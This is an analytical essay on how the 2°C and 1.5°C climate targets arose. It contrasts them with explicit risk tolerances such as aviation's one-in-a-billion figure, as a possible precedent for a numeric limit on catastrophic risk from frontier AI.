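# Climate temperature targets as a precedent for a numeric limit on catastrophic AI risk

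## What a temperature limit is and how it differs from a risk tolerance

Almost every government in the world has agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Both are headline numbers, meaning publicly known figures that many actors use to judge whether a danger is staying within bounds. Governments chose them without first deciding how much risk they were willing to accept, although the numbers are easily mistaken for a statement of acceptable risk. Some people now want a comparable number to mark how much danger from artificial intelligence is too much. Whether climate offers a good precedent depends partly on what kind of numbers 2°C and 1.5°C are.

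The AI proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that every developer of frontier models should keep to an explicit limit on risk, and reports that no developer had set one in the form it recommends.

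### What "2°C above pre-industrial" measures

A temperature limit is a ceiling on the rise in global average surface temperature above the pre-industrial level. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *The 1.5°C global mean warming target*, scientists calculate this rise by averaging air and sea temperatures over the whole globe for each month, subtracting the long-term mean of a baseline period, and then smoothing out the year-to-year swings to find the trend.

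The usual baseline for measuring warming is 1850 to 1900. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, chose those years for its special report on 1.5°C because they are the earliest period with near-global observations. The IPCC treats them as an approximation of pre-industrial conditions. "Pre-industrial" is a loose label, since factories and steam engines were already common by then.

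In the same report, the IPCC measured warming as a thirty-year average because natural variability pushes single years up and down. A single year above 1.5°C therefore does not breach the 1.5°C limit. A thirty-year average centred on today includes fifteen years that haven't happened yet, so the present level of warming has to be estimated from the trend. The IPCC estimated that human-caused warming had reached about 1°C in 2017, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.2°C, and was growing by about 0.2°C per decade.

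### The treaty wording

The duty behind temperature targets dates from 1992, when governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Article 2, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, commits them to the "ultimate objective" of stabilising the concentration of greenhouse gases at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means human-caused. They should reach that level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to stay out of danger and for economic development to continue sustainably. The article gives no number, and it refers to the concentration of gases in the air rather than to temperature.

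The meaning of "dangerous" therefore matters a great deal. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) points out that the convention is binding international law, ratified by countries all over the world, and that the phrase is not easy to interpret. By then, 2°C had become the most prominent interpretation, an idea that started with an economist's passing remark in the 1970s.

Governments put the figure into a treaty in December 2015. In Article 2.1(a) of the *Paris Agreement* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office print, 2016), the parties aim to keep the rise in average world temperature since pre-industrial times "well below 2°C" and to keep "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The first aim is a result, while the second is weaker because a government can pursue efforts without ever reaching the goal. The article doesn't define how far below 2°C counts as "well below".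 It comes closest to a statement about risk in the reason it gives at the end of the paragraph, that limiting the rise to 1.5°C would "significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change".

Both figures are outcome limits, which apply to a result in the world, such as warming, rather than to an activity that causes it, such as burning coal. The distinction matters because no government controls the planet's temperature. A government has some control over the emissions from its own territory, and the Paris Agreement leaves the size of those cuts to national pledges, which are countries' own climate plans (officially, nationally determined contributions). Under Article 4, each country must prepare a pledge and submit a new one every five years, and each is supposed to go further than the last. Collectively, the parties aim for emissions to peak as soon as possible and for emissions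 and removals to balance in the second half of the century. But Articles 2 to 4 contain no formula for dividing the permitted warming among countries, and the world could still pass 2°C even if every country carried out its pledge in full.

### What a risk tolerance contains

A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that a decision-maker will accept. It has three parts, and it stops being usable if any of them is missing. "No more than one chance in a thousand" means very little until someone adds a chance of what, and whether the thousandth applies to each year, each flight or each century. In symbols, for a harm H, a period T and a ceiling p, the decision-maker undertakes to keep

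P(H happens within T) ≤ p.

Where harm can be measured, Campos and colleagues prefer a slightly different form, probability times severity per unit of time. A limit of this form treats a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion the same as a 10% yearly chance of losing $100 million, because the expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases. Where severity is hard to measure, they would describe a harmful scenario in words and limit its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. There is no obvious way to put a dollar figure on human extinction, so the second form seems more natural for catastrophic AI risk.

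The standard example of a risk tolerance comes from aviation, where the US figure is usually given as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The binding regulation is *System Safety Assessments* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Under it, each catastrophic failure condition in the systems of a large airliner "must be extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. Catastrophic means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Extremely improbable means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the whole operational life of all airplanes of that type. The number comes from the FAA's guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which translates "extremely improbable" into an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or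 less. The tolerance therefore specifies an outcome (multiple deaths from a system failure), a unit of exposure (one hour of flight), and a probability (10⁻⁹).

The history of the figure shows what it is to derive a limit from a level of risk. In the 1960s British regulators were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the probability of a severe accident, from any cause, at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems accounted for 10% of such accidents. That left a ceiling of one in ten million for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total turned out to be impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

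10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

None of these inputs is precise, and the hundred is an assumption. But anyone who thinks the final figure is too lax or too strict can say which step is wrong.

The number applies to each failure condition separately. Campos and colleagues present it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, equal to one per 114,155 plane-years, but that figure covers only one failure condition on an airplane flying continuously. With a hundred such conditions, the British arithmetic allows one catastrophe per ten million flight hours, or one in about 1,140 years of continuous flying. The FAA does not treat the number as a target for accident rates. Its engineers use it alongside judgement and the ban on catastrophic single failures, and a manufacturer whose calculations meet it still does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

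### What is missing from the Paris wording

In Article 2.1(a), governments named a level of warming, but they did not give a probability of staying under it, an amount of harm they were prepared to accept, or an end date. The paragraph therefore has none of the three parts of a risk tolerance in usable form. Warming of 2°C is a cause of harm, and the harms themselves appear only as "risks and impacts".

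The missing probability matters partly because scientists can't say exactly how much warming a given quantity of emissions will produce, so any plan for cutting emissions comes with odds. The IPCC (2026) glossary defines a "1.5°C pathway" as a path of emissions with roughly a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of either keeping warming below 1.5°C or returning it to 1.5°C by around 2100 after an overshoot (a period of some decades above the limit). A plan can therefore be called a 1.5°C pathway even if it has an even chance of failing. Scientists supplied those odds, and governments did not write them into Article 2. Scientists also supplied the odds for carbon budgets, which state how much CO2 the world can still emit for a given chance of staying under a given limit.

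Next to one in a billion, one in two looks reckless. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the two probabilities attach to different things. A catastrophic failure condition in an airliner kills people, more or less by definition. Crossing 1.5°C raises the chance of many harms, some of them catastrophic, and how far it raises them is a separate uncertainty. A full calculation of climate risk has to go through both steps:

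P(harm | emissions) = Σ P(harm | warming) × P(warming | emissions),

where the sum runs over every level of warming that might follow from the emissions. A temperature limit picks out one level of warming in the middle of this calculation. It leaves open how likely the world is to stay below that level, and also how likely the harm is if it does.

The harm that a given amount of warming would cause can be very uncertain. One feared consequence of warming is a breakdown of the Atlantic thermohaline circulation, a pattern of ocean currents that warms the regions around the North Atlantic. Jaeger and Jaeger discuss an assessment by Kuhlbrodt and colleagues (2009) in which experts' estimates of the probability of a breakdown this century ranged from 0 to 80%. Computer simulations suggested that limiting warming to 2.5°C would avoid a breakdown, and the estimated damage to European fishing, farming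 and coasts was much smaller than the word "catastrophe" implies.

A hypothetical risk tolerance for this one danger is at most a 1% chance that the circulation breaks down before 2100. To convert that into a temperature limit, someone would need a far better idea than those experts had of how much warming would start the breakdown, and would then have to repeat the exercise for ice sheets, harvests and everything else. The resulting limit might be 2°C, or it might be well above or below that.

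### Focal points

A number that people use to coordinate can be useful even if no one derived it from a level of risk. Jaeger and Jaeger give the example of a dozen strangers from all over the world who will each get a million dollars if they all manage to meet in Paris on Sunday at noon. They have not agreed on a meeting place, but there is a good chance that they will meet under the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the others to go there. This can work even if the tower isn't the most convenient spot in Paris.

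The Eiffel Tower is a focal point, an option that people converge on because each expects the others to pick it, whether or not it is the best one. Any answer to such a puzzle is correct if enough people give it. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reports trying these puzzles on a sample he admits was unscientific. Respondents had to meet a stranger in New York City, with no instructions about where or when. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

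People coordinate more easily on an option that is the only one of its kind. Schelling asked people to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

Focal points can also help people coordinate when their interests differ. In another of Schelling's games, two players each had to name heads or tails. If both said heads, the first player got $3 and the second $2. If both said tails, the first got $2 and the second $3. If they disagreed, neither got anything. Of the 22 people in the second position, 15 said heads. They accepted the smaller prize because they expected the other player to say heads.

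Schelling's players could not talk to each other, whereas governments negotiate for years, and the evidence is mixed on whether focal points still matter when people can talk. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an experiment by Isoni and colleagues (2014), in which pairs of players had 90 seconds to bargain by computer over disks worth money. The researchers placed some disks nearer to one player, though position made no difference under the rules. In many games, each player held out for the other to give in, and the layout did little to settle the dispute. But in one lopsided layout, the favoured player earned 10% more on average over 72 matches. The effect was real but modest, and only a few dollars were at stake.

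There are three main views of what a headline number for a global danger should be. Jaeger and Jaeger think 2°C works as a focal point and can do so without scientific proof that it is the right number. Critics of the temperature limits reply that a single outcome number misleads people who try to use it as a guide. Others, including Campos and colleagues in the case of AI, think the number should be a stated limit on the probability of a stated harm.

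## How 2°C became the international target, 1975 to 2010

The first known suggestion of a 2°C limit dates from the 1970s, and governments formally adopted the figure in 2010. In between, its supporters gave several different reasons for it, which changed more often than the number. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) searched negotiating texts, scientific papers and expert reports for the source of the target and concluded in *2°C* that it has no clear origin. However, a few documents contain both the number and an explanation for it.

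### Nordhaus's rough guess

In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to estimate the cost of keeping atmospheric CO2 at a reasonable level. He needed a limit for his model and knew of nobody who had proposed one. As a first approximation, he argued that human influence should stay well within the natural long-term range of the climate. Most sources put that range at around 5°C in either direction, with the present climate near the warm end. Warming of more than 2 or 3°C above the current average would therefore take the world outside anything observed in several hundred thousand years.

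His model limited CO2 instead, to double the original concentration. Estimates at the time of the surface warming from that doubling ranged from 0.6°C to 2.4°C. He also tried ceilings of 50% and 200% above the original level. In all three cases, the cheapest plan was to leave emissions largely uncontrolled until the 25-year period centred on 2020.

Nordhaus called the process of setting these ceilings "deeply unsatisfactory", both empirically and theoretically, and defended the results only as "rough guesses". He wasn't certain whether more or less CO2 would be better for the world.

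In 1977 he repeated the remark about 2 or 3°C in another paper, with a graph that Jaeger and Jaeger identify as the first suggestion of 2°C as a critical limit. When one of them asked him about it in 2010, he had forgotten it. He measured warming from the temperature of the 1970s, when the world had already warmed a little, so his 2°C was looser than the modern target of 2°C above the pre-industrial level.

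Better evidence about past climates came roughly a decade later, from an ice core drilled at Vostok in Antarctica. According to the Jaegers, it supported his claim by showing that in the last 100,000 years the world had hardly ever been much more than 2°C warmer than it was around 1800. But the same natural range includes conditions that would be terrible to live in, such as an ice-covered Europe and changes in sea level of over 100 metres.

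### The lower threshold in the 1990 report

The 2°C figure came up again in the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a forerunner of the IPCC set up by two UN agencies and an international council of scientific unions. According to Cointe and colleagues, the proposal to make 2°C an upper limit emerged at the group's 1987 conference in Bellagio, Italy. It then appeared in *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (1990), edited by Rijsberman and Swart. The contributors had agreed on the targets and written the summary at a meeting in Rotterdam that April.

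A 1990 report named two temperature limits, 1°C and 2°C. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the upper limit was set at 2°C because "grave damage to ecosystems" and non-linear responses were expected to become much more likely above it. Non-linear responses are out of proportion to the extra warming, such as a sudden collapse. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) quotes the report's warning that exceeding 1°C might already bring "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and extensive damage to ecosystems. A government looking for a safe level in 1990 could have taken 1°C from the same report.

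The advisory group also made a new argument for 2°C, based on the damage that warming would do rather than on the range of past climates, which Nordhaus had used. The two arguments are compatible, but there is no obvious reason why they should lead to the same figure. Rijsberman and Swart wanted governments to act on the group's targets immediately, then review and adjust them periodically as the science improved.

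### The German calculation of 1995

The most explicit calculation came from the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the federal government. WBGU prepared *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) as a statement for the first conference of the UNFCCC's parties, held in Berlin that spring. The council first decided how much climate change people and nature could tolerate, then calculated which emissions would keep the world within those limits. Most earlier studies had started with an emissions path and calculated the resulting climate. WBGU called its exercise a thought experiment.

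One of its two principles was the "preservation of creation". The council took this to mean that the global average temperature should stay within the range of the recent geological past, which had shaped today's environment. The warmest point in that range came in the last interglacial, the warm period before the last ice age, when the smoothed global average reached 16.1°C. The council added a margin of half a degree and compared the result with the temperature of its own day, 15.3°C:

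16.1 + 0.5 = 16.6°C (highest tolerable temperature)

16.6 − 15.3 = 1.3°C (warming still allowed in 1995)

The council's sum stops there. To express the limit relative to the pre-industrial level, the Jaegers add the 0.7°C by which the world had already warmed:

1.3 + 0.7 = 2.0°C.

The result depends directly on the margin. If m stands for its size, the limit is

16.1 + m − 15.3 + 0.7 = 1.5 + m.

The same method gives 1.5°C with no margin and 2.5°C with a margin of one degree. The council did not explain why it chose half a degree. In the main text it calls the margin a precaution, which is odd because a larger margin permits more warming. The precaution was against asking too much of climate policy. The council deliberately set all its bounds wide and presented the resulting emission cuts as a minimum.

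The other inputs were uncertain too. A 2021 IPCC estimate puts the last interglacial at 0.5°C to 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial period. Even if everyone accepts the half-degree margin, adding it to that range allows any limit from 1°C up to the original 2°C. In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, Pielke repeats the sum with only the bottom of that IPCC range, gets 1°C, and concludes that the target has lost its scientific basis.

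The council based a limit on the rate of warming on its other principle, avoiding unreasonable costs. It judged that society could just about bear climate costs of 5% of gross world product, a share similar to what West Germany was then transferring to the East each year from the national product. Most published estimates put the cost of warming by 0.2°C per decade at only 1–2% of world product, but they left out droughts, floods and storms. The council thought 5% was realistic with those included, so it set 0.2°C per decade as the maximum rate. It called the assumptions behind this an "educated guess". The permitted rate fell to zero as the temperature approached 16.6°C, so warming was supposed to slow well before the temperature reached that ceiling. Later international agreements kept the ceiling but not the limit on the rate.

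Staying within these bounds did not look especially hard in 1995. The council calculated that humanity could still emit nearly 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon in total. Emissions would eventually have to fall almost to zero, but this could happen over several centuries. After a transition of about five years, cuts of just under 1% a year for more than 150 years would be enough.

### The European decision and its lost partner

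Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, chaired the Berlin conference. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, whose reasoning lay behind the council's temperature range, later became the council's chairman. The Jaegers attribute much of the 2°C target's political success to him. They write that by convincing Merkel of the target, he started the process that brought it to the world's attention fifteen years later.

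In 1996 the EU's environment ministers adopted the 2°C target, with Merkel among the signatories. According to Carbon Brief, they were the first political body to support it formally. Citing the serious risk and very high speed of warming, they said it should not exceed 2°C and that "therefore" CO2 concentrations below 550 parts per million (ppm) should guide efforts to limit emissions.

The link between the two figures depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. A common approximation is

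ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀),

where ΔT is the eventual warming, S is the climate sensitivity, C is the concentration and C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration, about 280 ppm. A level of 550 ppm is almost a doubling, so it goes with 2°C only if S is about 2°C. That was possible, but it was on the low side. Cointe and colleagues give a long-standing range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and a best guess of 2.5°C to 3°C. If S is 3°C, then 550 ppm leads to about 2.9°C of warming, and even 450 ppm leads to slightly more than 2°C. Other greenhouse gases add to the warming from CO2.

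By the late 2000s, negotiators usually paired 2°C with 450 ppm. They had responded to the science by keeping the temperature limit and lowering the concentration, rather than keeping 550 ppm and admitting that it meant nearly 3°C. This made the target much more demanding than the one the ministers had adopted. Studies were also finding serious damage at lower temperatures than before, which was a reason to lower the temperature limit, but it stayed at 2°C.

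### From Kyoto to Cancún

For some years after 1996, the 2°C limit mattered little in negotiations. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries up to 2012 but does not mention 2°C. The EU proposed the 2°C limit again in 2005, as governments began to discuss what should follow Kyoto.

At a summit of the G8, a group of large industrialised countries, American diplomats reportedly removed references to 2°C from a draft proposed by Merkel, by then German chancellor. Carbon Brief dates this to 2008, but 2007 seems likelier because Germany hosted the G8 that year. The American objection shows that the figure had become politically important before any global agreement contained it.

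In 2009 the G8 and the Major Economies Forum accepted the 2°C target. The Forum brought together the EU and sixteen countries, including China, India, Brazil and Russia. Cointe and colleagues explain the change partly by the fact that a concentration limit would have determined fairly precisely how much carbon the world could still emit, while a temperature limit was vaguer and left more room to argue about each country's share. The large emerging economies were wary of any commitment that might restrict their growth, and China had tried to shift the discussion to energy efficiency. Meanwhile, the poorest and most vulnerable countries, including small island states, were asking for 1.5°C.

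The same thing happened on a larger scale at the Copenhagen climate conference that December. Negotiators had spent two years on a package that linked the temperature to a greenhouse gas concentration, a year for emissions to peak, and emissions cuts by 2020 and 2050, but they could agree only on the temperature. The conference only took note of the resulting Copenhagen Accord, which was not legally binding. Governments formally adopted the target a year later in the Cancún Agreements, undertaking to hold the rise "below 2°C above pre-industrial levels".

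### Whose "scientific view"?

The leaders at Copenhagen justified the figure by "recognizing the scientific view" that warming should be below 2°C. The G8 had used almost the same words that summer. The IPCC, the obvious source for such a view, had not recommended a limit. In 1990 an IPCC working group on policy responses stated that its purpose was not to select or recommend political actions. In its 2007 report, the IPCC wrote that science could only partly support a definition of dangerous climate change, because any definition "inherently involves normative judgements".

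The IPCC's 2007 report quotes the advisory group's upper limit from 1990 and describes the EU's target as an example of governments trying to define acceptable climate change, though it endorses neither. The Jaegers' further claim that no IPCC document had ever discussed the 2°C target is therefore too strong.

Politics also had some influence on the science. Studies of emission cuts often used 550 ppm as a benchmark, and the IPCC's 2001 report, in a passage that Cointe and colleagues quote, said this might be because the number came up so often in political discussion. Researchers studied the figures that politicians were using, and the existence of those studies then made the figures look more scientific.

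Individual researchers argued for particular limits, but not all of them chose 2°C. A paper from IPPR, a British think tank, put the threshold for heavy agricultural losses and water shortages no higher than 2°C, and relied on the precautionary principle for the remaining uncertainty. The Jaegers point out that an influential 2001 study of water shortages seemed to justify 1.5°C, although it ignored people's ability to adapt. A 2006 paper by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues, which the IPCC cites, put the danger level at 1°C above the temperature in 2000. A diagram in the IPCC's 2001 report coloured several kinds of risk from white to red as the world warms. Most of them turned red at around 2°C above the 1990 temperature, which is closer to 2.5°C above the pre-industrial level.

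According to the Jaegers, for decades European politicians followed the 2°C target because they thought it expressed a scientific view, while the scientists who had introduced it treated it as political. Each group could therefore leave the other to justify the number.

### Attempts to justify 2°C by costs and benefits

Economists could in principle have set the limit by cost-benefit analysis, in which they estimate the money value of the damage each policy would avoid, subtract the policy's cost, and choose the policy with the largest difference. If tightening the limit from 3°C to 2.5°C would avoid more damage than it costs, the limit should be tightened, and the same test then applies to going below 2.5°C. The best limit is the one at which the marginal benefit (from the last bit of tightening) equals the marginal cost. Finding it requires knowing how costs and benefits change at every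 level of warming.

In 2005 the EU stated that the benefits of a 2°C limit outweighed the costs. It cited IPCC estimates that 2.5°C of warming could cost 1.5–2% of world GDP, and that cutting emissions would slow growth by an average of 0.003% a year. The Jaegers took these figures at face value and estimated that tightening the limit from 2.5°C to 2°C would, by 2100, avoid damage worth about 0.5% of GDP and cost about 0.07%. Since the benefit is about seven times the cost, these figures support tightening the limit to 2°C, but they also support going further. The best limit would be 1°C or even 0.5°C if the figures were right.

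Nordhaus had long since dropped his rough guess, and his 2008 model gave a very different answer. On its optimal path, warming would eventually reach about 3.5°C, around 2200. Between 3°C and 4°C, avoiding another half degree brought benefits worth about $1 trillion and cost about the same. Both figures are present values, meaning that he gave less weight to costs and benefits further in the future.

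The economist Nicholas Stern, in a well-known review for the British government, found a far stronger case for action. He put the benefits of his proposed policy at 5–20% of GDP per year and the costs at around 1%. He recommended stabilising greenhouse gases at about 550 ppm of CO2 equivalent. People had once thought this level would limit warming to 2°C, but later studies associated it with considerably more. Because his figures compare the policy as a whole with doing nothing, they show that action is worth its cost but not how far it should go.

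The Jaegers filled that gap by drawing cost and benefit curves that fit Stern's numbers, assuming that warming would otherwise reach 5°C and that returning to pre-industrial CO2 levels would cost somewhat more than 10% of GDP a year. On these curves, a limit of 2°C "looks quite reasonable". So cost-benefit analysis can support 2°C, but also 3.5°C or less than 1°C. Discounting explains only part of the disagreement. Nordhaus's figures and the curves fitted to Stern's also differ greatly in the cost of returning to pre-industrial temperatures and in how quickly damage grows with warming. The Jaegers saw no convincing reason to prefer the curves that lead to 2°C.

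They also doubted that the method suits a problem of this size. It requires a single measure of everyone's welfare, and a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that in many cases no such measure can respect everybody's preferences. An analyst assessing a bridge can take the existing economy as given and add up the bridge's effects, but two centuries of climate policy would help shape the economy itself.

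### In what sense nobody derived it

The German council calculated the 2°C figure from the temperature of a past climate, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The calculation didn't include a probability of harm or a level of acceptable risk. The British regulators who certified Concorde also relied on a convenient round number, but they started with an accident rate and ended with a probability of failure.

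Some of the people behind the German calculation described its limitations in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*. Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues wrote that such thresholds generally have to come from "political or societal judgments on the basis of scientific insight". They added that weighing costs and benefits justifies a hard limit only if damage rises extremely fast just beyond it. Such catastrophic changes were possible, but nobody could yet say reliably at what temperature they would begin.

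The evidence still narrowed the choice considerably, and it could not have credibly supported a limit as high as 8°C. Past climates gave reason to worry about warming of more than a degree or two, as did studies of ecosystems, water and food. Most limits defended on these grounds lay between 1°C and 3°C, and even Nordhaus's much-criticised optimum was only a little higher.

Within that range, governments also had to consider what they could achieve. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues describe 2°C as a political consensus on what policymakers at the time thought both realistic and tolerable. They found no scientific assessment that had recommended a particular target. In their view, 2°C is a compromise between what is possible and what is desirable, and does not separate a safe world from a dangerous one.

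## How 1.5°C was added and became the main goal

The countries that pushed for 1.5°C had very little power. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) is a negotiating group of about forty countries in the Pacific, the Caribbean and the Indian Ocean. They have small economies and produce a tiny share of the world's emissions. AOSIS was campaigning against the 2°C limit before governments formally adopted it, and by 2015 it had got a lower number into the treaty.

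### The island states' campaign

In about 2008, AOSIS was considering whether to ask for more in the climate talks. According to Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target*, AOSIS commissioned scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research to study what 2°C of warming would do. A former negotiator for Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific country, recalled that going above 2°C would clearly be "disastrous" for the country.

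That December, in a submission to climate talks in Poznań, Poland, the group proposed that avoiding harm to small island states be "one of the key benchmarks" for any long-term goal (quoted in Wild Singapore News, *Island States Seek Tougher U.N. Climate Deal*, 2008). *Why 1.5C matters*, by James Fletcher and Bill Hare, traces the 1.5°C proposal to the same meeting. Fletcher was later St Lucia's environment minister and Hare his science adviser, so they are describing their own side's campaign. They write that the target was "never about feasibility; it was about safety", and that even 1.5°C would do the islands considerable harm.

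Earlier arguments for 2°C relied on past climates or on global costs and benefits. AOSIS instead started with particular places that might disappear and looked for a temperature at which they would survive. This approach is closer to a risk tolerance because it includes a specific harm, although it still lacks a probability.

By September 2009 the campaign had a slogan, "1.5 to stay alive". In a press release printed by the Solomon Times (2009), AOSIS paired 1.5°C with a greenhouse gas concentration below 350 ppm, a level the atmosphere had already passed. The approximation that links concentration to eventual warming shows how cautious this was:

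ΔT = S × log₂(350 / 280) ≈ 0.32 × S.

The islands' figure would lead to about 1°C of warming if climate sensitivity is 3°C, and just under 1.5°C if it is 4.5°C, the top of the long-standing range. Unlike the European ministers' 550 ppm, it allowed for climate sensitivity being higher than expected.

At the Copenhagen conference in December, Grenada's prime minister, Tillman Thomas, spoke for AOSIS and asked for a limit "well below 1.5 degrees Celsius". According to Common Dreams, a campaigning American news site, more than 100 nations had backed the slogan by then, including the African bloc. But the larger developing countries, including China and India, did not support 1.5°C, and some people blamed Tuvalu for splitting the developing world. Webster cites an account of the final hours in which Chinese delegates wanted the figure removed from the text. The president of the Maldives, Mohamed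 Nasheed, replied, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" The Copenhagen Accord kept 2°C as its goal and promised only to consider 1.5°C.

A year later, in Cancún, the island states again failed to get 1.5°C adopted as the limit, but they secured a review. Fischlin (2016), in *A new science-policy interface*, writes that governments agreed to pursue 2°C only on condition that they would review it periodically. The first review, scheduled for 2013 to 2015, had to examine whether 2°C was adequate for the convention's objective of avoiding dangerous interference with the climate, and to consider strengthening the limit to 1.5°C. The scientists who proposed 1°C and 2°C in 1990 had also asked for periodic revision, but governments had now set a date for it and named a specific alternative to consider.

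### What the experts concluded about 2°C

The scientific part of the review was the Structured Expert Dialogue, in which government delegates questioned experts face to face. Fischlin and the other facilitator published their conclusions in the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015). Seventy-three experts took part in four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015. Thirty came from the IPCC, and most of the rest from UN agencies, other international bodies and regional organisations. Delegates asked about 260 questions and got more than 330 answers.

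People had often spoken of 2°C as a "guardrail", a limit that guarantees protection as long as warming stays below it. The facilitators concluded that this idea "no longer works". Warming of 0.85°C was already causing harm that many people could not adapt to. At 2°C, coral reefs and Arctic sea ice would be at high risk, and poor people with little capacity to adapt would be at very high risk. They proposed treating 2°C as a "defence line" instead, an upper limit that governments should defend stringently while preferring less warming.

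There was less evidence on 1.5°C than on 2°C because few studies had looked at that level of warming, so the IPCC's experts improvised a way to compare the two limits. They had already graded the main climate risks on a scale, and counted a move from one grade to the next, such as from "very low" to "low", as one unit. On average, the risks were half a unit higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C. The experts also expected that up to half of the world's coral reefs might survive at 1.5°C, and that most species could move fast enough to keep up with the changing climate. But a 1.5°C limit would cost more and depend more heavily on removing CO2 from the air, and it might slow poverty reduction. The facilitators acknowledged that the science was "less robust" than for 2°C but still advised pushing the line as low as possible.

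Delegates also asked what level of harm was safe. The experts answered that this depends on a value judgement, and that current warming could be unsafe for a village already facing severe damage. Petra Tschakert, an IPCC author who had worked on livelihoods and poverty, pressed this point at the session in Lima in December 2014. On the IPCC's scale, the risk to the world economy at 2°C was only moderate, but Tschakert was concerned that a global total can look tolerable because it leaves out the people who lose most. The poorest people own so little that their ruin hardly affects a country's GDP, and many of them do informal work that national statistics miss. Common Dreams quotes Tschakert calling the floods, droughts and heatwaves of a 2°C world "utterly unacceptable risks" for the poor and marginalised. Tschakert did not think that any single global temperature captured those losses well,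 and suggested monitoring locally when and why people find their lives becoming unacceptable.

Governments had the same argument in a more technical setting, an IPCC meeting in Yokohama in March 2014, where they had to approve a diagram that showed risks rising with temperature. The draft had dotted lines at 2°C and 4°C. St Lucia asked for a third line at 1.5°C, with support from several other island states, Mali, France and Germany. Others objected that this would amount to recommending a policy, although the draft already had a line at 2°C. The governments eventually approved the diagram without any lines.

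Scientific findings contributed to the case for a lower limit. Forster notes in *1.5°C* that newer estimates had sea levels rising faster than earlier assessments predicted. But nobody in the dialogue identified 1.5°C as the point where danger begins, and the facilitators doubted that any threshold could be called safe. The main change was political. The people most exposed to the damage had refused to let others decide what was tolerable, and had found a forum where governments had to listen.

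### The Paris bargain

The review nearly ended without a result. Negotiators met in Bonn in June 2015 to decide what to do with the experts' conclusions. Chiew, in *2013-2015 Review*, reports that four rounds of consultations, one including a six-hour session, ended without agreement. They tried again in Paris in December. According to ECO's *Unstructured Indecision* (2015), a campaigners' newsletter, Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, China and India, tried to limit the conclusions to procedure. It then objected to the draft decision, which still contained three options on whether to move to 1.5°C. The dispute mattered because, as Mathiesen and Arguedas Ortiz explain, the conference can base its decisions only on science it has officially accepted.

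Even so, *1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas, 2016) concludes that 1.5°C got into the treaty mainly because of the expert dialogue. That is plausible even though the working group could not agree on conclusions. After Copenhagen, 141 countries had signed up to an accord built around 2°C, and without a scheduled review, governments might have stopped considering 1.5°C. The review kept it on the agenda for five years and gave supporters of the lower limit a UN document that called the 2°C guardrail "inadequate". In the same document, the facilitators suggested keeping warming "well below 2°C", the phrase that governments then used in the Paris Agreement.

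Supporters of 1.5°C also needed more countries on their side. The talks worked by consensus, so a majority could not impose a target, but it could make refusal embarrassing. When the Paris conference opened, all the major blocs backed 2°C, according to BusinessGreen's *Paris climate talks*. By the second week, 106 countries had endorsed 1.5°C, a majority of those present. The French hosts asked St Lucia to help run a key part of the negotiations, and Fletcher and Hare credit the hosts with strong support. The EU joined African, Caribbean and Pacific countries in a "High Ambition Coalition".

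The large emitters got several things in return. The 2°C limit stayed in the text, countries committed only to pursue efforts toward 1.5°C, and each country would still write its own pledge. The large emitters also got protection on loss and damage, the negotiators' term for harm from climate change that people have been unable to cope with or adapt to. A lower limit made this issue more sensitive because the world was more likely to exceed it, and vulnerable countries could then cite a broken promise when they asked for money.

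*Reading Between the Red Lines* (Burkett, 2016) describes how the two sides settled their dispute over loss and damage. AOSIS insisted on a separate provision for it, while developed countries, above all the United States, refused any agreement that exposed them to compensation claims. The United States had earlier resisted both the provision and the 1.5°C limit. The final agreement included the provision as Article 8, with no clear source of funding. The accompanying decision states that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

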